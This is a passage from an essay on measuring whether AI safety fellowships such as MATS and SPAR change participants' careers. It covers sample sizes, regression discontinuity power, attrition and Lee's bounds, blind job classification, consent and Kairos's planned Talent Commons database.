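| A cohort of 60 | 60 | 60 | 25 points |
| MATS offers and waitlist, summer 2026 | 126 | 63 | 21 points |
| MATS offers and everyone else, summer 2026 | 126 | 2,077 | 13 points |
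| A SPAR round | 500 | 500 | 9 points |

An effect of 5 or 10 points is more realistic for an AI safety fellowship. Detecting 10 points takes about 376 people in each group, and detecting 5 points takes about 1,500, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample. Only SPAR comes close to these numbers in a single round, and Kairos, which runs it, expects to accept well over 500 people this time. But SPAR is part-time and remote, so its effect may be smaller.

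Following all 2,077 of MATS's rejected applicants instead of the 63 on the waitlist lowers the minimum detectable effect from 21 points to 13. Even a million rejected applicants would lower it only to 12, because the study would still have only 126 applicants who received offers. Including the extra applicants would also bring back most of the selection bias.

Crossovers make the problem worse. In the earlier example, they shrank the gap from 20 points to 12, which raised the number of people needed in each group from 94 to 261.

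*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) mostly starts with the effect researchers want to detect and calculates the sample size they need. This order is better for a program because the effect worth detecting depends on cost. If a place costs $30,000 and a funder would pay $300,000 for one more person in the field, the program needs an effect of at least 10 percentage points to be worth funding. A study that can only detect effects of 25 points or more will probably miss an effect that would justify the money.

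A small study can also mislead when its result is statistically significant. With 15 people per group, only a gap of 35 percentage points or more is significant at the 5% level. If the true effect is 10 points, the study has about a 9% chance of getting a significant result, and any such result will overstate the size of the effect by a factor of at least 3.5. About one in 15 of those results will have the wrong sign.

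Small cohorts also make it hard to detect changes in outcomes measured on a scale. CFAR's randomized comparison of 15 people with 17 could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. In CFAR's later study, self-efficacy rose by 0.16 standard deviations, and a lottery would need more than 600 people per group to detect a change that small.

### Why a cutoff needs more applicants than a lottery

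In a regression discontinuity study, accepted applicants all have high scores and rejected applicants all have low ones. This makes it hard to separate the effect of admission from the tendency of high scorers to do better anyway. A lottery doesn't have this problem, because winners and losers have similar scores.

NCEE's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008), a report for the US Department of Education, cites a result of Goldberger's from 1972. If scores follow a normal distribution and the cutoff is at the average, a regression discontinuity study needs 2.75 times as many people as a lottery for the same precision. The multiplier comes from the correlation ρ between an applicant's score and whether they get in:

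multiplier = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

With half of the applicants admitted, ρ is about 0.80 and the multiplier is 2.75. With 10% admitted, ρ falls to about 0.58 and the multiplier to 1.52. The 1.52 figure also appears in NCEE's table for different cutoffs.

The factor of 1.52 compares a program that admits the top 10% by score with a lottery that also admits 10%. That lottery needs about 2.8 times as many people as one that admits half, so the program needs about 1.52 × 2.8, or 4.2, times as many people as the half-admitting lottery. Since a lottery that admits half needs about 750 people in total to detect a 10-point effect, the program would need roughly 3,200 applicants.

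These figures all assume that a single straight line relates scores to outcomes across the whole range of scores, which lets the evaluator use every applicant. In practice, evaluators use only applicants within a set distance of the cutoff, called the bandwidth, and lose most of their sample. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* (Deke and Dragoset, 2012) reanalyzed data from four education studies and found that regression discontinuity needed between 9 and 17 times as many students or schools as a randomized trial, mainly because of the bandwidth restriction. If the same ratios held for AI safety programs, detecting a 10-point effect would take between about 6,800 and 12,800 applicants. MATS had 2,203 in summer 2026, and SPAR had 6,000 in its latest round.

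The number of applicants can also be a poor guide to a study's effective size. *Small Study Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Swartzentruber and Kaizar, 2022) proposes a measure that also accounts for how densely applicants' scores cluster around the cutoff. A study of 300 applicants with many scores near the cutoff may provide more information about a program's effect than a study of 2,000 applicants who mostly score far below it.

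Academic researchers often run underpowered studies too. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) examined 64 analyses in political science and found that only 22% had 80% power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. An effect of that size is about 10 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome with a 40% base rate.

An evaluator can find out whether a study is worth running before looking up anyone's career, because a power calculation mainly needs the admission scores and a guess at the base rate. The rdpower software, described in *Power, Sample Size, and Minimum Detectable Effect Calculations for RD Designs* (2026), does this calculation for regression discontinuity designs. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* discusses its use when researchers have everyone's scores but can afford to collect outcomes for only some applicants. Most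 AI safety programs are in this position.

### When a few people produce most of the value

The long-tail objection also raises a problem of sample size. Kairos, for example, assumes "heavy-tailed returns to talent" and focuses especially on roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants. If a few people account for most of the impact, measuring total impact would be better than counting jobs, but the average for a small group would vary greatly depending on whether it included one of those people.

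Suppose one person in 60 contributes 60 units of value and everyone else contributes one. Two groups of 60 drawn from this population will contain different numbers of exceptional people more than two thirds of the time. A group with none produces 60 units and a group with one produces 119, so an evaluator could easily conclude that a useless program had doubled or halved its participants' impact. The program would have to roughly triple the average contribution for a study of this size to have 80% power.

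Counting only the exceptional people doesn't help much, because a study would need almost 1,400 people in each group to detect a doubling of their frequency from one in 60 to two in 60. Case studies of individual alumni will probably remain the best evidence about exceptional outcomes, though they involve guesswork. Comparing job rates is still useful, provided nobody treats the result as an estimate of total impact.

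### What an inconclusive result means

One person in the discussion of the September 2026 audit worried that a small study would fail to find an effect and everyone would conclude that the program didn't work. Another replied that this conclusion would be a misreading, and that evaluators have better ways to report such a result.

A confidence interval is the simplest way to show the uncertainty in a result. If 30 of 60 accepted applicants and 24 of 60 rejected ones enter the field, the gap is 10 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from −8 to 28, so the program could be slightly harmful or very helpful. With 1,000 people per group and rates of 41% and 40%, the interval runs from −3 to 5. Neither gap is statistically significant, but the larger study is strong evidence against an effect of 10 points, while the smaller one provides very little evidence either way.

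An equivalence test makes that distinction formal. The evaluator first decides which effects are too small to matter, such as those under 5 points in either direction. The test is passed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5, and the evaluator can then conclude that any effect is probably too small to matter. With 60 people per group, the interval extends about 15 points on each side of the estimate, so the study could not pass even if the two groups had identical results. Passing becomes possible at about 520 people per group, but an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero requires around 1,600 per group.

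A Bayesian analysis shows how much the data should change someone's mind. For example, a funder might expect an effect of about 7.5 points, with a standard deviation of 5, and need at least 5 points to justify the grant. Before the study, the funder thinks there is a 69% chance that the effect is that large. After seeing the 10-point gap in groups of 60, the funder should raise this to 76%. If five cohorts of the same size average a 10-point gap, it should rise to 90%.

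This is more useful than hearing five times that the result wasn't significant. But it depends on the funder's starting beliefs, and a skeptic who began near zero would end up lower. Evaluators should therefore publish the estimate and its standard error so that readers can combine them with their own expectations.

Evaluators shouldn't explain an inconclusive result by using the observed effect in a power calculation. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* warns that the resulting power estimate is often unreliable, since the observed effect in a small study is mostly noise. Reporting the minimum detectable effect avoids this problem.

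### Combining cohorts and programs

A program with 30 places would need 13 cohorts to reach 376 accepted applicants. MATS could reach that number in three or four rounds, but it would need about five rounds like summer 2026 to detect a 10-point difference, because its waitlist is much shorter than its list of offers. These figures also assume the program's effect stays constant, which is doubtful when programs and the job market change quickly.

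Pooling data from several programs is faster. With 40 accepted applicants and 40 comparable rejected ones from each of ten programs, a study could detect an average effect of about 10 points.

However, the data from one program alone could detect only effects of 31 points or more, and the effects of any two programs would have to differ by about 43 points for the study to reliably tell them apart. A ranking of the ten would mostly reflect chance. An evaluator can improve the individual estimates by pulling each one toward the overall average. If true effects vary between programs with a standard deviation of 5 points, each program's own result should get only about 17% of the weight, and the average of all ten should get the rest.

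### Finding out what happened to people

Large samples don't help if the evaluator can't find the people in them. *Navigating the path to a biomedical science career* describes a survey of 306 current and former trainees on a research training grant. The researchers couldn't find a current email address for 88 of them, and only 98, about a third, completed the survey. Rejected applicants have less reason to reply than these trainees, who had all received support from the program.

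Public records usually cover more people. *Early Career Outcomes of Embedded Research Fellows* traced the careers of 87 former health research fellows, 79 of them through LinkedIn, and excluded only four people for lack of reliable employment data. *Development and assessment of a sustainable PhD internship program* used LinkedIn, laboratory websites, PubMed and other public sources for both interns and a comparison group, and checked each job in two sources where possible.

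Programs can search more thoroughly than Christopher Clay did because they have their applicants' names, so they don't have to look for profiles that mention a fellowship.

Kairos used an AI agent to search for the current jobs of all the participants in its records, and staff then checked each apparent success by hand. They found about 80 people in full-time roles at core AI safety organizations. Kairos calls the figure conservative and thinks its programs deserve credit for a large fraction of these careers, partly because many of the people had attended no other program. The lack of other programs isn't strong evidence of this, since someone who found a job after SPAR had little reason to attend another, whether or not SPAR helped.

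Kairos could run the same search on the people it rejected. The search will miss some jobs in both groups, and checking only the apparent successes can't recover them. If it misses a fifth of the jobs in each group, a true gap of 10 percentage points will look like 8. This error is fairly harmless, but searching harder for fellows than for rejected applicants, for example by asking the fellows' mentors where they had gone, would be much worse.

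Surveys are still necessary to measure skills, motivation and job quality, but evaluators should keep survey results separate from those of the public search. Fellows reply to surveys more often than rejected applicants do, so an evaluator who uses replies to fill gaps in the search will find a larger share of the successes it missed among fellows than among rejected applicants.

### Deciding what counts

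The organizers and the evaluator need to agree on what counts as working in AI safety before they see any results, because the categories are hard to define. The 2025 MATS alumni survey lists 94% of respondents from cohort 8.1 as working at an AI safety organization and 100% as working at a frontier lab. Either the two categories overlap almost completely or there is a mistake. The analysis also treated a missing answer about funding as a "no".

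An evaluator who tries five definitions of AI safety work at two different dates runs ten tests. If the tests were independent and the program had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be about 40%. The definitions overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Evaluators can avoid this problem by naming one main outcome and one date in a public document before the search starts, and labeling everything else as exploratory.

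The person classifying jobs shouldn't know who got into the program, so someone else can copy each applicant's later job titles, employers and dates into a list, remove the fellowship, and shuffle accepted and rejected applicants together. Some entries will still be recognizable, but most won't. A second person should classify a sample independently. If the two often disagree about which jobs count, the definition should be revised. A language model could do the classifying cheaply, but it should be given the same list.

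### Measuring speed

Suppose a program only helps people enter the field sooner, and everyone in both groups eventually enters it. Accepted applicants start their first roles at an even rate over the 12 months after the admission decision, and rejected applicants start theirs at the same rate between months 6 and 18.

| Months after the decision | Accepted, with a role | Rejected, with a role | Gap |
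|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| 12 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 18 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The program saved each person six months, but an evaluator who measured full-time work after eighteen months, the outcome the audit suggested, would conclude that it had no effect.

The evaluator can recover the six months by recording when each person started and adding up the gap over time:

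average months gained = sum over all months of (accepted share with a role − rejected share with a role)

Some people will usually never find a role, and adding up the monthly shares keeps them in the calculation until the end of the follow-up. Averaging the waiting times of only those who found a role would leave out the slowest and the unsuccessful. A program that helped weaker candidates find jobs after a long search could then look as if it had slowed people down.

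Recording when each person found a role, not just whether they did, can also reduce the number of people needed. If nearly everyone finds a role and waiting times have a standard deviation of 8 months, 28 people per group are enough to detect a wait shortened by six months. Detecting a three-month difference takes 112 per group. The advantage shrinks when many people never enter the field.

The evaluator has to measure the time to a first role from the admission decision. Suppose a fellow finishes the program six months after the decision and starts a job in month eight, while a rejected applicant starts one in month four. If the evaluator counts the fellow's time from graduation, she took two months and seems faster than the applicant, even though she started four months later. The evaluator also has to decide whether a second fellowship counts as a first role, and to identify people who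 already had a job offer when they applied.

A comparison with earlier cohorts would be especially misleading now. Kairos used to think its most promising participants took one to three years to start having an impact, but now estimates five to nine months. It attributes the change mainly to people feeling much more urgency. Rejected applicants presumably feel it too, so a program that compared this year's fellows with those of two years ago would count the effect of this urgency as its own.

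### When one group replies more often

Attrition is the loss of people from a study because the evaluator can't observe their later outcomes. If it affects accepted and rejected applicants differently, it can hide a real effect or create a false one.

Suppose a program accepts 100 people and rejects 100 similar ones. Half of the accepted group enter the field, compared with 40 of the rejected, so the true effect is 10 points. The evaluator surveys everyone, and people with good news are more likely to answer:

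| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| In the field | 50 | 40 |
| Replied to the survey | 80 | 50 |
| Replied and in the field | 45 | 28 |
| Success rate among those who replied | 56% | 56% |

The effect has vanished. Successful people are overrepresented in both groups, but more so among the rejected, where half of the people are missing.

The error can also go the other way if the rejected applicants who find jobs are the least likely to reply. If only 15 of the 40 who found jobs replied, along with 35 of those who didn't, the rejected group's success rate would appear to be 30%, and the program's effect would appear to be 26 points. Because the evaluator sees only the replies, they can't tell which of these happened.

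Rejection seems to make people less willing to answer surveys. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* surveyed applicants to a grant scheme that chose some winners at random. Among applicants who knew their results, 61% of lottery winners replied, compared with 24% of those the panel had rejected. Five of the 14 people who passed the panel but lost the draw replied. In a later group surveyed before hearing the outcome, 68% replied.

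### Lee's bounds

*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) gives a method for calculating how far uneven attrition could distort a result. The method assumes that acceptance can only make someone more likely to reply, so anyone who would reply after a rejection would also reply after an acceptance. Under this assumption, 50% of each group in the example would reply whether accepted or rejected, and another 30% of the accepted group replied only because they were accepted.

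The evaluator can't identify the extra 30 people among the 80 replies, so Lee's method removes 30 people in two ways, to find the lowest and highest possible success rates. Removing 30 people who are in the field leaves 15 of 50 in the field (30%), and removing 30 who aren't leaves 45 of 50 (90%). The rejected group's rate is 56%, so the effect is between −26 and 34 percentage points. This range doesn't include random error.

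For a yes-or-no outcome, the width of the bounds depends almost entirely on the difference in reply rates:

width = (accepted reply rate − rejected reply rate) / rejected reply rate

The alternative is to assume nothing and fill in the missing people with all successes or all failures. With 80% of the accepted group replying, the two methods compare as follows:

| Rejected applicants who reply | Width of Lee's bounds | Width with no assumptions |
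|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7 points | 45 points |
| 70% | 14 points | 50 points |
| 60% | 33 points | 60 points |
| 50% | 60 points | 70 points |

Lee's method worked very well in his own study of Job Corps, an American training program for disadvantaged young people, which used data from a randomized trial. Researchers could observe wages only for people with jobs, and at week 90 about 54% had no recorded wage. Lee's bounds put the effect on wages between 4.2% and 4.3%, because both groups were about equally likely to have a job and he had to remove hardly anyone. His bounds were also fairly narrow at the end of the four-year follow-up, when a method that assumes nothing about who is missing gave bounds from a 75% fall in wages to an 80% rise.

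*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, reported less informative bounds. The estimated effect on one yes-or-no outcome was 15 percentage points, but the bounds ran from −10 to 31. To calculate them, the researchers had to remove 29% of the control group's results. A reader who suggested Lee's method for the Animal Advocacy Careers trials warned that it tends to give very wide bounds when attrition is substantial and uneven.

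The bounds depend on assumptions that may not hold for a fellowship. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (Ghanem, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2022) points out that the method requires random assignment, and that acceptance must affect everyone's willingness to reply in the same direction. But a fellow who had a bad experience might ignore a survey they would have answered as a rejected applicant hoping to get in next time. The bounds also apply only to people who would reply whether accepted or rejected. If the rejected applicants weren't chosen at random, selection bias adds to these problems.

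Ghanem and colleagues propose using people's outcomes from before the program instead. Their method doesn't need random assignment, but it gives only bounds for yes-or-no outcomes, and those earlier outcomes would provide little information when almost nobody starts out in the field.

Good records can narrow Lee's bounds. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) shows that information predicting the outcome tightens them, and that perfect prediction would reduce them to a single number. Application data on earlier research could help, though it predicts careers far from perfectly. Ghanem and colleagues also describe a method that uses the number of attempts needed to reach each person, so an evaluator should record how many reminders each person got.

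Getting more rejected applicants to reply would help far more than any of these corrections. If their reply rate rose from 50% to 75%, Lee's bounds would narrow from 60 points to 7. One commenter on the audit suggested paying them $50 each to complete a survey. For the 63 people on MATS's waitlist, this would cost about $3,150, which is very little compared with the cost of a cohort.

### Consent and shared records

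The consent checkbox that the auditor proposed for application forms would also help prevent uneven attrition. If a program asks for consent only after the decision, and 80% of accepted applicants agree but only 50% of rejected ones do, the evaluator is missing as many people as in the survey example. Some people will refuse on the application form too, but they answer before the program decides, so the decision can't affect their answer.

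When a program asks applicants for consent, it should tell them that it may look up their jobs and publications even if it rejects them, for how long, and whether it will share their scores with outside researchers. It should also tell them that refusing won't hurt their application, which is easiest to guarantee if reviewers can't see the answer. For older cohorts that never gave consent, a program can include everyone if it relies on a legitimate-interests assessment instead, so the choice of legal basis affects the quality of the evidence as well as privacy.

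Talent Commons, the shared database that Kairos is building, is at an early stage. In a job advertisement titled *Contract Software Engineer*, Kairos sought someone to start by the end of July 2026 and spend three to five months building the system, including the consent process and a log of who had viewed what. The advertisement listed MATS, Horizon, Constellation, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours as examples of organizations that would use the database. Kairos has since said that it is piloting the database with several American organizations and expects to expand it soon.

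Talent Commons is mainly meant to help organizations find people to hire or admit. Kairos hopes the database will also help track the impact of programs, and *Head of Talent Operations*, another Kairos advertisement, lists tracking placements as one of the role's duties. However, Kairos hasn't said whether programs will add the applicants they reject. Without them, the database would provide better data on placement rates but no comparison group.

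Candidates will be able to see everything on their database profiles and opt out at any time, so an evaluator would have to check whether rejected applicants opt out more often. If the database works as intended, it will also help narrowly rejected applicants find jobs. This is good for the field, but it shrinks the gap between accepted and rejected applicants that an evaluator is trying to measure. Programs would therefore need to record which applicants got a referral through the database.

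Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) mentions a project on outcome standards that was still only an idea in late August. The organization, then called Open Philanthropy, had raised the same idea after an earlier call for proposals in effective giving, where it saw a wide range of methods for estimating counterfactual impact.

Even if the project goes ahead, it may not reach AI safety programs. Coefficient Giving's Effective Giving & Careers team issued the careers call, but a different team, which works on global catastrophic risks, made the $50 million grant to Kairos. The careers team did judge its most common type of grant by career changes per dollar, and one of its 28 grants will help a fellowship for economists measure its long-term effects. With that much influence, Coefficient Giving could require grant applicants to report a response rate,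 a fixed definition of success and the later careers of the people they narrowly rejected.
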